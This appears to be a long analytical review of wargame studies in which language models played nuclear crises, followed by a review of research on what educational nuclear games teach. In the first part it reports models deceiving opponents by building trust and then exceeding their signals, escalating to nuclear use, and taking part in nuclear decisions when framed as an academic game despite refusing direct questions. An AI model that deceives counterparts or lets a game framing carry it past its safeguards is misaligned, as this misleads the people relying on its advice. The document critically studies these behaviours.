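The game also included accidents. Whenever a side chose an option at 125 or above, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the game would replace it with an option up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. This represents accidental escalation well, because the opponent has to guess whether the move was deliberate, but the accidents could only make a crisis worse.

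### What the 95 percent counts

King's College London's summary, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of games. It also states that crossing the tactical threshold was less common than threatening to do so. These statements sound contradictory because the first is a count of games, while the second is consistent with a count by model.

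| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above (125+) | 100% | 100% | 93% | 21 of 21 games |
| Tactical nuclear use or above (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% | 20 of 21 games |
| Strategic nuclear threat or above (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% | 16 of 21 games |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% | Three launches |

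The 95 percent figure refers to the 20 games in which at least one side reached 450 or higher. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. Coincidentally, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 percent of games too. King's College London describes this as "threatening nuclear strikes", which is too strong because a side could reach this level just by announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

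Even "tactical nuclear use" is not quite accurate, because the band from 450 upwards includes two options, at 850 and 950, that only threaten a strategic strike. Payne doesn't mention leaving them out, and he reports three occasions on which a side made such a threat when the tactical threshold had not been crossed. If these came from three different games in which nobody later used a nuclear weapon, the number of games with actual nuclear use would fall to 17 of 21, or 81 percent. The count also appears to include moves that reached 450 or higher only because of an accident. The exact finding is therefore that in 20 of 21 games at least one side, by choice or by accident, made a move ranked at or above a tactical nuclear strike.

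The results look much less alarming when counted by move instead of by game. According to the LessWrong post, no model made more than 11 percent of its moves at this level. The 21 games had 329 turns, or about 31 moves per game counting both sides, so even a rare choice will turn up in many games. If each move had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include at least one such move. At 9 percent, about 95 percent of games would.

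Full-scale nuclear war happened three times, but only Gemini chose it, on the fourth turn of a scenario about a feared first strike. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical strikes and a final warning, and an accident raised each to 1,000, the top of the escalation ladder. Both games then ended, so GPT-5.2 could not tell its opponent that the launch was a mistake. Payne reports all this, but also writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach the top of the ladder, which its choices do not support.

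### Deadlines, deception and surrender

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It reached the tactical level in 17 percent of its appearances in open-ended games and 100 percent of its appearances in games with a deadline. Against other models, it lost every open-ended game but won 75 percent of those with a deadline. Payne concludes that a model which looks safe in one test may be dangerous in another, which is the study's most useful lesson for evaluating such systems. The deadline may not be the whole cause, because the games with deadlines also had different stories, including one about regime survival and one about an imminent attack. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story.

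Payne also finds that the models deceived each other. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. At higher levels it mostly went further than it had announced, which Payne interprets as building trust in order to exploit it. The rules make deception harder to judge. Payne describes a turn in which neither side sees the other's signal until both have moved, although another passage suggests that signals can influence the same turn. If each side sees the signal only after moving, the signal can affect its sender's reputation but can't warn the opponent about that move. In one game Payne treats GPT-5.2's last move as a surprise attack after many turns of restraint, but GPT-5.2 had signalled exactly the nuclear campaign it chose. Its opponent, Gemini, had forecast a conventional attack.

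No model chose any of the eight concessions, and opponents de-escalated after a move at 450 or above in only 4 of 28 cases. In *Shall we play a game?*, an essay for general readers, Payne (2026) calls the missing concessions perhaps the most alarming result. The scoring offers a simpler explanation for part of their absence. Because territory depended on the gap between the two moves, a concession lost more ground than standing still. The models did not see the numbers, but they saw the results of every turn and could learn from them.

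The rules also penalised nuclear attack lightly. A game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides launched everything in the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win before the other retaliated.

### Older experiments with older models

In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations, and most of the models escalated. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that arms races developed in these simulations, a few ended in nuclear use, and escalation came suddenly, with no predictable pattern. Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted with details of the scenario. Because this study had human players, it is better evidence than Payne's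 on whether models are more aggressive than people, but it offered no nuclear options.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Payne improved on them by giving the models long games, a memory of what the opponent had done and a reputation to protect. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, instead tested whether a model gives the same answer twice. They wrote 76 scenarios on escalation and 75 on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, varied the country and the wording, and gave every version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. A single run of a game is therefore weak evidence about the model that played it.

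The models Payne tested are also out of date. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which compared six models with students in the same crisis simulations, was using Claude Sonnet 4.6 by March 2026. By the end of that year, newer generations had replaced all three of Payne's models. His percentages describe the versions he tested, and nobody knows whether their successors would play the same way.

### Four explanations for the escalation

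In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) replied to Payne that games between language models provide data about language models and very little about how people would fight. They blame the escalation on the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private.

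This explanation is plausible, but no one has tested it by changing a model's training data. It also can't explain why models behaved so differently from one another. In the same scenario about alliances, GPT-5.2 playing itself never went beyond nuclear signalling, while a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities. Companies train their models on much the same public literature, so the difference probably comes more from later training. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 restrained until it faced certain defeat. Panda and Reddie misreport this as a hypothesis that such training causes escalation.

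Training data can also make models look peaceful. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), language models played a simplified Cuban Missile Crisis 60 times, and 93 percent of the paths ended in de-escalation. The models may simply have reproduced the real outcome from their training data. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes Napoleonic wargames in which an AI-run France always invaded Russia in 1812, regardless of earlier events in the game.

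Scenario wording may also contribute to escalation. In the first-strike scenario, Payne told each model that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". The regime-survival prompt mentioned the nuclear taboo but added that "all options must be considered". Models don't always follow such hints, however. Claude opened one first-strike game by returning its forces to their starting positions, citing significant gaps in the intelligence about an attack. Petrov had similar doubts about his computer.

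Jensen and colleagues measured the effect of wording more directly by adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons rose by about 8 percentage points for the Chinese model DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, another Chinese model. The other five models showed no significant change. The country the model advised had a larger effect than the wording. The average share was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real nuclear doctrines.

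Which actions are available seems less important, since including a nuclear strike is evidently not enough to make models choose it often. Jensen and colleagues gave the models five options, two of them nuclear. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that the goals a game sets can lead AI players to escalate. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The players wrote their own moves and, in the first version, set their own aims. That crisis ended without war, though with some nuclear demonstrations. In the second version, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and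 Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

| Study | Goal | How the models moved | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Gain territory, often by a deadline | Chose from 30 options | 20 of 21 games, possibly counting some threats |
| League and Dawson, first two versions | Set by the players themselves | Wrote their own moves | None in battle |
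| League and Dawson, third version | Red must settle the dispute on its terms | Wrote their own moves | Yes |
| Jensen and colleagues | None beyond recommending an action | Chose from five options, once | Under 2% of answers |

This pattern suggests that goals and scoring contribute more than the menu. League and Dawson are rightly more cautious about their own result. They ran each version only a few times, do not name the models, and changed both the goals and how moves are made from Payne's game. Jensen and colleagues asked their models single questions, so the models had no losing position to escape. Other model runs, described in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, mostly ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining, and any nuclear use was usually limited.

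League and Dawson propose an experiment that could separate the causes. It would use one model version and one scenario, and vary only whether the players choose from a menu and whether the game gives them a goal. They estimate that it would take a few hundred runs, which is a small number for software. Also varying whether the game penalizes mass death would show how much of the escalation comes from the scoring.

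### What AI players reveal about AI advisers

"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios. According to AI Frontiers, governments won't do this because there is too little data to train a model for such decisions and an enemy could manipulate the information it receives. Payne is more worried about models that already advise human strategists. Whether his results apply to those models depends on how similar playing a leader is to advising one.

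Some of the findings probably do carry over. A model's advice may change with the goal and the deadline in the question, so an officer who asks how to win by Friday may get a more aggressive answer than one who asks what to do. Advice can also change when the question stays the same. In 24 percent of the escalation prompts that Jensen and colleagues used, a model recommended a nuclear option in some of its five answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer would have to ask more than once to notice the inconsistency, and a consistent answer is not necessarily a good one. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

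The 95 percent figure depends on the length of the games, the scoring and the accidents, so it is not the chance that an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. The game setting also affects whether models will answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that several models refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A military system might have different instructions, documents and safeguards, so neither the refusals nor the game moves reliably show how it would behave.

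Payne's results also can't show that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons, because no people played his game. Models used nuclear weapons in 20 of his 21 games, and Pauly found that senior American players used them in two of 26, but differences in the games' rules could help explain the gap. In the RAND mathematicians' game of 1954, whose rules rewarded striking first, people playing the superpowers opened with hydrogen bombs. Tom's Hardware's *LLMs used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of AI war games* notes that Payne has published his code, so researchers could have people play under the same rules.

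A model's recommendation matters only if somebody acts on it, and none of these studies measured whether a person would accept the advice, notice a bad argument or ask for another option. Measuring this requires experiments with human players.

### Models as opponents, advisers and scenario writers

Language models may be more useful in games for people than as replacements for the players. The best-tested example is using a model as the opponent. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026), a report for George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a November 2025 game in which fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives faced ChatGPT, in the role of Russia, in an Arctic crisis. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort. When Norway tried to board it, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard ships,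 protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic oil and staged video footage that made the boarding look like aggression. The attachés disagreed about whether to keep pushing or hold back, the sort of dilemma a good human opponent creates.

ChatGPT never made a direct nuclear threat. Its instructions penalized escalation, so this is further evidence, though from a single game, that scoring shapes what models do. Experts on Russia thought its play was too logical and that real Russian leaders would be more volatile. Players who faced only this opponent might underestimate the risk of nuclear threats, while players who faced Payne's models might expect a nuclear strike in almost every crisis.

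Some participants also felt that ChatGPT increased the pressure whatever NATO did. This complaint is more serious for teaching escalation, because players can't learn about inadvertent escalation from an opponent that would have escalated anyway. A designer could check for this before using a model by playing the same crisis many times with a cautious NATO and many times with an aggressive one. If Russia behaves the same way in both, the model is a poor opponent for this purpose.

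A live model is harder to use as an adviser in a game about trust, because the designer has to know how often the adviser is right, and an invented political crisis may have no right answer to compare its advice with. Snow Globe, which lets intelligence analysts play alongside AI characters, can show how people and models work together, but that is a different task. For public games, it would be better for the designer to decide in advance which warnings are false and use the model only to write the adviser's words.

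Writing scenarios is the least risky job for an AI model, because people can check the text before anyone plays. Panda and Reddie recommend using models to draft scenarios, prepare answers to questions players might ask and sort through debriefing notes. A model could also write dozens of versions of a missile alert, some real and some false. Someone would still have to check that players couldn't identify the false ones by their style.

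## What people learn from playing

Only one randomised experiment appears to have compared playing a nuclear game with reading. Students who read newspaper articles changed their views at least as much as students who played DEFCON, a commercial strategy game. This result counts against the premise that play teaches more than reading or watching, but one experiment can't settle the matter. Further evidence comes from games about other conflicts, trials of health games and a 1983 television film about nuclear war.

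### Four things a player might learn

Players could learn facts, such as how long a missile takes to arrive. They could also come to understand how a crisis unfolds, including why moving bombers to reassure an ally might alarm an enemy. Playing may change their attitudes to nuclear weapons and their willingness to do something about these weapons. For each of these outcomes, there is a better measure than the one usually used.

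| Outcome | Usual measure | Better measure |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | A quiz right after play | The same quiz a month later, also given to people who read the facts |
| Grasp of how a crisis unfolds | Asking players whether they understand more | Asking players how each side in an unfamiliar crisis would interpret a move |
| Attitudes to nuclear weapons | Agreement with a list of statements | The same list, with a comparison group and a well-disguised purpose |
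| Willingness to act | Asking what people intend to do | Counting who writes a letter, donates or joins a group |

A game can change people's factual knowledge, their understanding of escalation, or their attitudes without changing the other two. A student may know how many warheads Russia has and still not see why Moscow might misread an exercise near its border. Attitudes are the hardest of the three to interpret because questions about them have no right answer. Someone who opposes nuclear weapons more strongly after a game may not understand them any better.

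### DEFCON and a folder of newspaper articles

A DEFCON player looks at an outline map of the world, modelled on the control room in the 1983 film *WarGames*. The player places missile silos, radar sites, air bases and fleets while a countdown runs from DEFCON 5 to DEFCON 1. Ships can fight and bombers can attack during the countdown, and at DEFCON 1 both sides can fire nuclear missiles. When a missile hits a city, the player sees a white flash and the number of dead in millions, but hears no explosion. The soundtrack includes coughing and a woman crying. The score depends on how many people the player has killed.

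Players can't prevent the war, so the game can hardly teach them how a crisis might end peacefully. The philosopher Miguel Sicart argued that it could still make them think, because even the winner of a nuclear war has lost. Waddington, Thomas and colleagues (2014) set out to test this at Concordia University in Montreal in *Education from inside the bunker*.

The researchers randomly assigned 141 college students to play DEFCON or read news articles. The players spent 60 to 75 minutes on the game's tutorial version. The readers spent 45 minutes with a folder of 15 recent articles from The New York Times and The Guardian, on subjects such as Iran's missiles and North Korea's threats. The researchers paid each student $15 and told them only that the study concerned representations of violence and learning. They turned away people who had never played a video game, because DEFCON is hard to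 learn.

Before and after, the students rated their agreement with 12 statements about nuclear war, weapons and power on a five-point scale. The total could range from 12 to 60, and a higher total was meant to indicate a more negative attitude to nuclear war. The questionnaire did not test factual knowledge, understanding of escalation or willingness to act.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
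|---|---|---|---|
| 68 students who played | 35.75 | 38.65 | +2.90 |
| 71 students who read | 35.87 | 39.64 | +3.77 |

Waddington and colleagues report that people who read the articles changed significantly more than people who played the game, with a p-value of 0.03. But the test statistic they give (F = 2.04) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.16, so a gap at least this large would occur about one time in six even if playing and reading worked equally well. The study gives no evidence that the game was better, and only weak evidence that the articles were.

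### Problems with the questions

Some of the change probably came from the questionnaire. To keep students from repeating their earlier answers, the researchers reworded the statements for the second round, and they seem to have reversed the meaning of some. One statement first said that it was a good idea for Canada to supply other countries with nuclear power plants, and the reworded version apparently said that it was not. Many people tend to agree with any statement they read, and anyone who agreed with both versions would seem to have turned against nuclear exports.

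Scores on this item changed more than on any other in both groups, by 1.49 points among readers and 0.84 among players, although DEFCON has no power plants in it. Without this item, the two groups' totals rose by nearly the same amount, about 2.3 points for readers and 2.1 for players.

The opposite problem affected an item about worry. Students first responded to the statement that they had never really worried about nuclear war and later, it seems, to the statement that they worried about it a lot. Someone who worried a little would reject both and be scored as less worried the second time, even if their level of worry had not changed. Scores on this item did fall in both groups.

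Another item was the statement that it was essential for Canada and the United States to produce as many nuclear weapons as possible. The two groups' average scores before the experiment were 1.66 and 1.90. If a low score meant a favourable attitude to nuclear weapons, as the scoring rule implies, these students overwhelmingly wanted unlimited production. That is hard to believe, because they also worried about how many countries had the bomb. More likely, the scores measured agreement with the statement, so a low score meant disagreement. In that case, both groups became slightly *more* favourable to producing weapons, but this was counted in the total as becoming less favourable.

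The groups moved in different directions on two items. Readers came to think a nuclear war within ten years more likely (from 2.92 to 3.15), while players came to think it less likely (from 2.88 to 2.76). Players also became slightly more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war, and readers slightly less. Waddington and colleagues suggest that DEFCON made nuclear war look so catastrophic that players expected governments to avoid it. That is possible, but even if the two treatments had the same effect on all 12 items, at least two items would show a significant difference by chance about one time in eight.

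### The players who changed least

How often students played video games made a large difference.

| How often the student played | Change after DEFCON | Change after the articles |
|---|---|---|
| Often | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| Sometimes | +4.5 | +5.1 |
| Rarely | +4.5 | +2.8 |

Frequent players' views hardly changed after DEFCON, perhaps because they had seen many simulated wars. Reading the articles changed their views much more. This is a problem for anyone who wants to reach young frequent players through a game, since they are the most likely to download it. Students who rarely played changed more after DEFCON than after the articles, but only 13 of them were in the DEFCON group, so this could easily be chance. Four women who were frequent players became much less negative after DEFCON, but that is too few to conclude anything about women.

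### What the students said

Waddington and colleagues interviewed 20 of the players for 15 to 45 minutes each, and the interviews are the best evidence that DEFCON made players think. They counted 26 comments that linked the game to the real world and expressed concern about nuclear war, and 14 that made the link neutrally. In another 11, players denied that the game had anything to do with reality.

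Several players disliked how detached they felt. One thought DEFCON was worse than shooting games, because in those the person who kills can also die, while in DEFCON the player controls other people's lives from a safe place. This is a good observation about nuclear command, and a questionnaire would have missed it. Another player objected to the crying woman because the designer had already decided what players should feel.

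Waddington and colleagues acknowledge that the interviews may have prompted some of this reflection. They asked players whether the game made them more worried about nuclear war, and whether anything was morally wrong with playing it. Players then made 17 comments about possible harm to other people, mostly children, and only two suggesting that the game might do others some good. The researchers didn't interview the readers, who might have had just as much to say about Iran.

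### What a comparison with articles can show

A teacher with an hour to fill could use a game or hand out articles. The articles take less time to prepare and need no computers, so the teacher may as well use them unless the game teaches more. Many studies compare a game with no teaching at all, which makes the game look better than it would against a good lesson.

The comparison can't show why the groups responded as they did, because the articles and the game differed in content as well as form. The articles said openly that nuclear dangers existed and named the countries involved. DEFCON contained no news and left players to draw their own conclusions. Researchers could test whether making the choices matters by having a third group watch a recording of someone else playing.

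The study also had no group that answered the questionnaires without playing or reading. Both groups' scores might have risen partly because the questions were reworded, and without such a group the size of that effect is unknown.

The study was also too small to detect a modest difference. If playing changed attitudes more than reading did by a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary), an experiment with about 70 students in each group would detect that difference only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take nearly 400 students in each group. The lack of a detected difference between DEFCON and the articles therefore rules out a large advantage for the game, but not a small one.

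### Playing one side of a conflict

PeaceMaker, a game about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, is closer to a crisis game in that players can end the conflict. They play as the Israeli prime minister or the Palestinian president and respond to events with diplomatic, economic or military measures. Their score depends on approval from both peoples, and a player who makes peace wins the Nobel Prize.

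Alhabash and Wise (2012) randomly assigned 68 American students to play one of the two roles in *PeaceMaker* for 20 minutes. Before and after playing, the students used a seven-point scale to rate seven statements about each people, such as whether it wanted peace. The researchers excluded ten students who gave extreme answers, but this did not change which results were significant.

| Role | View of Palestinians | View of Israelis |
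|---|---|---|
| Palestinian president | 3.77 to 4.03 | 3.92 to 3.42 |
| Israeli prime minister | 3.54 to 3.69 | 4.08 to 4.05 |

Alhabash and Wise give good evidence that students who played the Palestinian president came to see Israelis less favourably. This was the game's clearest effect, even though its rules rewarded players for satisfying both peoples. They also conclude that the role improved students' views of Palestinians, but the evidence for that is weak. Students who played the Israeli prime minister also warmed to Palestinians a little, and the difference between the roles was only 0.11 points, well within what chance would produce.

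Students' stated opinions had changed, but a quicker test of their reactions found no change. The researchers flashed a photograph of an Israeli or a Palestinian for less than a tenth of a second, then showed a Chinese character and asked whether the character was pleasant. Feelings about the person in the photograph tend to influence the answer. *Playing their game*, an experiment with 172 participants, again found that stereotypes changed in line with the role people played.

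This suggests that the choice of role in nuclear games deserves more thought. On the Nuclear Brink always has the player advise an American president. An American student might learn more from advising the Russian or Chinese leader, but the PeaceMaker results suggest that the student could come away with a lower opinion of the United States rather than a better understanding of both countries. Alhabash and Wise compared two roles but had no group that read about the conflict instead, so their results don't show whether playing works better than reading.

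Older research gives a reason to expect that playing a game might change people's views. Alhabash and Wise draw on studies of self-persuasion, in which people change their own minds by making a case. In a 1966 study, smokers who played the role of non-smokers and tried to persuade others to quit changed their view of smoking more than people who only received the arguments. A classroom debate fits this theory better than DEFCON, where players don't have to argue for anything, or PeaceMaker, where they mostly choose from lists of measures.

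### Classes that students enjoyed

In March and April 2024, students at two universities in Barcelona debated nuclear weapons in a simulated European Parliament. García Juanatey, Rajmil and Morales designed the exercise to make students more aware of the weapons' danger and help them understand how European positions on deterrence differ and change. They judge it effective based on the students' speeches and the debriefings.

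A speech shows that a student can explain and defend a political position. Judging how much the simulation contributed would require comparing it with speeches from before the exercise, or from a class that learned the same material another way. The organisers also wanted to foster peace values, and students who sense what their teachers hope to hear may well say it in a debriefing.

*Can't Get No (Dis)Satisfaction* (Raymond, 2014) describes an eight-week run of Statecraft, a computer simulation, with 34 students in an introductory international relations course. In Statecraft, teams govern fictional countries, trade or fight over resources, and try to keep six domestic factions content. Raymond hoped that practice would weaken the students' tendency to judge a decision by its outcome instead of the reasoning behind it. Someone with this tendency would praise Petrov only because no missiles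 landed. In four class exercises, students also imagined that their team's plan had ended in disaster and wrote a short history of how it happened.

Students were already negotiating when class began, and they rated Statecraft 4.35 out of 5 as an enjoyable and worthwhile experience. But Raymond could not detect a change in how they judged decisions. Six surveys asked how satisfied they were with their team's decisions, and almost everyone was satisfied from the start. The share satisfied with the results of those decisions was 92 percent in the first survey and 72 percent in the last.

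Students enjoyed the game Statecraft, but didn't think it had improved their decision-making any more than ordinary teaching had. When Raymond asked them to rate how much each had helped, they gave the game an average of 3.88 out of 5 and the lectures, readings and discussions 3.87.

Raymond admits that satisfaction was a poor measure and suggests a better test. Students would judge fictional decisions before and after the simulation, knowing both the reasoning behind each decision and its result. This test would suit a nuclear game well. Half the students could read about an officer who doubted an alarm that turned out to be false, and the other half about an officer who had the same reasons for doubt but faced a real attack. If the game had taught students to judge the reasoning, both groups would rate the officers' decisions similarly.

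Raymond also reviews earlier studies comparing simulations with ordinary teaching in political science, most of which found that simulations had a small advantage or none. In one, students who did a short role-play answered multiple-choice questions better than students who held a discussion, but the two groups did equally well overall. Raymond's own 2010 study found no significant difference in exam scores.

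Students can be absorbed in an exercise without noticing what a teacher considers the main danger. *Testing the Strategic Simultaneity Conundrum* describes a large classroom simulation in which students played EU and NATO leaders during simultaneous crises in Ukraine and the Taiwan Strait. The students were strongly engaged but showed little concern about nuclear escalation.

### Larger effects in other subjects

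Games about health have done much better than DEFCON. *Effectiveness of Digital Serious Games on Knowledge and Attitudes* (Huang, 2026) reviewed 40 randomised trials with 8,764 participants, on subjects from cancer to vaccination. The games improved knowledge by 0.66 standard deviations more than the alternatives did, and attitudes by 0.50. The difference in knowledge would put the average player ahead of about 75 percent of the comparison group.

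Most public nuclear games take a single short session, and Huang's figures for such sessions are lower, at 0.43 for knowledge and 0.30 for attitudes. Some comparison groups received no teaching, and some recent games came with videos or classroom lessons, so the games may not have caused all of the gains.

The results also varied greatly from trial to trial. Huang calculates that the effect on knowledge in a new setting could plausibly fall between −0.97 and 2.29, so a new game might do much worse than ordinary teaching or far better. *Does gamification improve university learning* likewise concludes that the effect depends on the setting, the game's design and the researchers' methods. A strong average for health games is therefore weak evidence about any particular nuclear game. Health is also an easier subject to teach through games, because doctors mostly agree on the facts and players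 can use them in their own lives. Strategists still disagree about whether a limited strike would end a war or widen it.

Kolek, Ropovik and colleagues (2023) provide a closer comparison for attitudes because they reviewed narrative games on many subjects. The average effect on stated attitudes was 0.24, which would put a typical player ahead of about 59 percent of people who had not played. Quicker, less deliberate reactions changed by 0.36, although they did not change in the PeaceMaker experiment. An effect of this size could matter if millions of people played, but a teacher would struggle to notice it in a class of 30.

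*A Meta-analysis of Learning Outcomes in Serious Games* (Șter and Curșeu, 2026) combined nine studies and found that scores improved by 0.64 standard deviations between tests before and after play. The same calculation for people in the DEFCON experiment who read articles instead of playing also gives an improvement of 0.64 standard deviations. The DEFCON scores measured attitudes rather than learning, but the matching results illustrate why a before-and-after gain can't show that a game works better than reading.

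No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared what people learn from nuclear games or games about the risks of AI with what they learn in other ways.

### Fear and The Day After

Films about nuclear war have reached far more people than nuclear games. ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, on 20 November 1983. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) puts its audience at about 100 million. Many people expected the film to turn Americans against the arms race.

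Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed Americans by telephone before and after *The Day After* on the evening it was broadcast. They found that the film had not transformed views on weapons or nuclear war. They also looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement. The one surprise was that the film helped President Reagan, as people rallied round him.

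For *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the film *The Day After* was broadcast and again afterwards. People had become less confident that they could help prevent a nuclear war, thought they were less likely to survive one, and wanted to survive it less. Yet they were more likely to intend to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

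The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak found also occurred in people who hadn't watched the film, which suggests that the publicity and controversy around it also had an effect. If some of that effect came before the broadcast, a survey that began the same evening would have missed it. The studies also measured different things, and intending to join a campaign takes much less effort than writing to Congress.

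Steyaert (1985) predicted that viewers would intend to do less, because the film frightened them without offering a clear way to remove the threat. Schofield and Pavelchak's respondents did feel more helpless, as this argument implies, but they intended to do more. A few DEFCON players were closer to Steyaert's prediction. They accepted that the game resembled reality but refused to worry, and one explained, "I would not be able to do anything to stop a nuclear war."

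A game could have an advantage over film because it can let people take action and see it work. DEFCON doesn't do this, since players can't prevent the war. Hair Trigger and Nuclear Decisions both let players reduce the danger, and Hair Trigger ends with a link to ways of getting involved. Its developers could count how many players follow the link and track what they do next, which would measure willingness to act better than any survey question. The Arms Control Association's *Film Perspective* expresses hope that a newer film, A House of Dynamite, will also lead more people to demand action, and cites survey data that suggest it might.

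### Learning from the discussion

Games for schools and officials usually end with a debriefing, and players may learn more from it than from the game. Raymond quotes the political scientists Victor Asal and Elizabeth Blake, who argue that students may need guidance and time to reflect to connect a simulation with the ideas behind it. If so, researchers who test a game and a debriefing together can't tell whether players learned from the game or the debriefing.

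To separate them, researchers would need four groups. One would play and then hold a debriefing, a second would only play, a third would read and then discuss the article with the same facilitator, and a fourth would only read. Suppose the average scores on a 20-question test about an unfamiliar crisis were as follows:

| | With discussion | Without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 16 | 11 |
| Article | 16 | 12 |

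In these invented scores, the discussion accounted for nearly all the learning, so the school could skip the game. If the score for the game with discussion had been 19 instead, the game would have been worth using even though it taught little on its own, because it gave players something to discuss.

No study of a nuclear game appears to have used this design. The gap extends beyond nuclear games. Simon (2026), who tested two educational escape games about local climate policy, notes that little is known about how such games and the reflection afterwards help people learn about that subject.

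The DEFCON interviews suggest that discussion could matter a great deal. Players expressed their most thoughtful ideas while talking with a researcher for up to 45 minutes, much like an individual debriefing. People who download a game and play it at home usually have no such conversation. They might still get some of the benefit if the game showed them what the other side had believed at each step and prompted them to explain their choices before revealing the result.

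### Other explanations for the results

Self-selection is a limited problem in these experiments. DEFCON's volunteers did not choose whether to play or read, so keen players could not sort themselves into one group. But the researchers recruited students and excluded people who had never played a video game, so the results may not apply to retired people who have never played one or to diplomats.

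Novelty could make a game look more effective than it is, because people pay attention to anything unusual. Alhabash and Wise limited play to 20 minutes, partly because earlier research had found that players' excitement fades after about 15, and tested the students immediately afterward, while the game was still fresh. In Huang's review, games played over several sessions had larger effects than games played once. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out novelty, because several sessions also mean more teaching time.

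Students can often guess what a researcher wants to hear. In the DEFCON experiment, they answered questions about nuclear weapons before and after playing a game about nuclear war for an hour, so the cover story about violence can't have fooled many of them. The students who read instead of playing could guess just as easily, so guessing may have raised both groups' scores without changing the difference between them much. Guessing is a more serious problem for studies without a comparison group. In the PeaceMaker experiment, it might explain why students changed what they said about the two peoples while their quick reactions to the photographs stayed the same.

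Publication bias arises when researchers publish successful trials but not failed ones. Kolek and colleagues looked for it and found very little. However, they judged half of the studies they reviewed to be at high risk of bias for other reasons, so the average result could still be wrong even if every study had been published. There are too few studies of nuclear games to check statistically for publication bias. Researchers have published some disappointing results for these games, but organisations that make games have less reason to publish a test in which their own game taught nothing.

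### How long the learning lasts

There is almost no evidence on how long players remember what a nuclear game taught them. The DEFCON students filled in the second questionnaire after playing or reading, and Waddington and colleagues report no test on a later day. Alhabash and Wise say their findings apply only to the short term. Raymond surveyed students during the eight weeks of Statecraft and again in a written debriefing afterwards, but reports no later follow-up. Even for health games, Huang calls for longer follow-up to see whether gains in knowledge and attitudes lead to lasting changes in behaviour.

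Without a follow-up test, an advantage for games could go unnoticed. According to research on self-persuasion, people hold a view longer when they have argued themselves into it. Suppose that players and readers both score 14 out of 20 on the day, and that a month later the players still score 12 while the readers have dropped to 9. An experiment that stopped on the first day would show a tie. Players could also retain less than readers, if they remember the flash over Moscow but forget why anyone fired.

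## Automation bias and its opposite in simulated military decisions

A game about human oversight of AI would have to teach players when to trust a machine, rather than to always or never trust it, because an alarm that is probably false one night can be almost certainly real on another. Researchers have tested how cadets, trainee officers and civilians respond to a machine's advice when some of it is wrong, though the decisions in these tests were much simpler than those in a nuclear crisis.

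### The same alarm on two nights

Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of nights without one. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on a quiet night is 1 in 10,000. A million such nights would bring 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 1,100 alarms would be real, so the chance of an attack after an alarm would be about 9 percent.

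In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack on a given night might be 5 percent. Over a million such nights, there would be 50,000 attacks, and the system would detect 49,500 of them and raise 950 false alarms. An alarm would then make an attack about 98 percent likely. In both cases, the alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The results differ because the odds before the alarm were so different.

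A player who launched on the quiet night would be wrong about ten times out of eleven, and one who dismissed the alarm during the crisis would be wrong about 49 times out of 50. Even with a 98 percent chance of an attack, a player could still have reason not to launch, because in the other 2 percent of cases launching would start the war.

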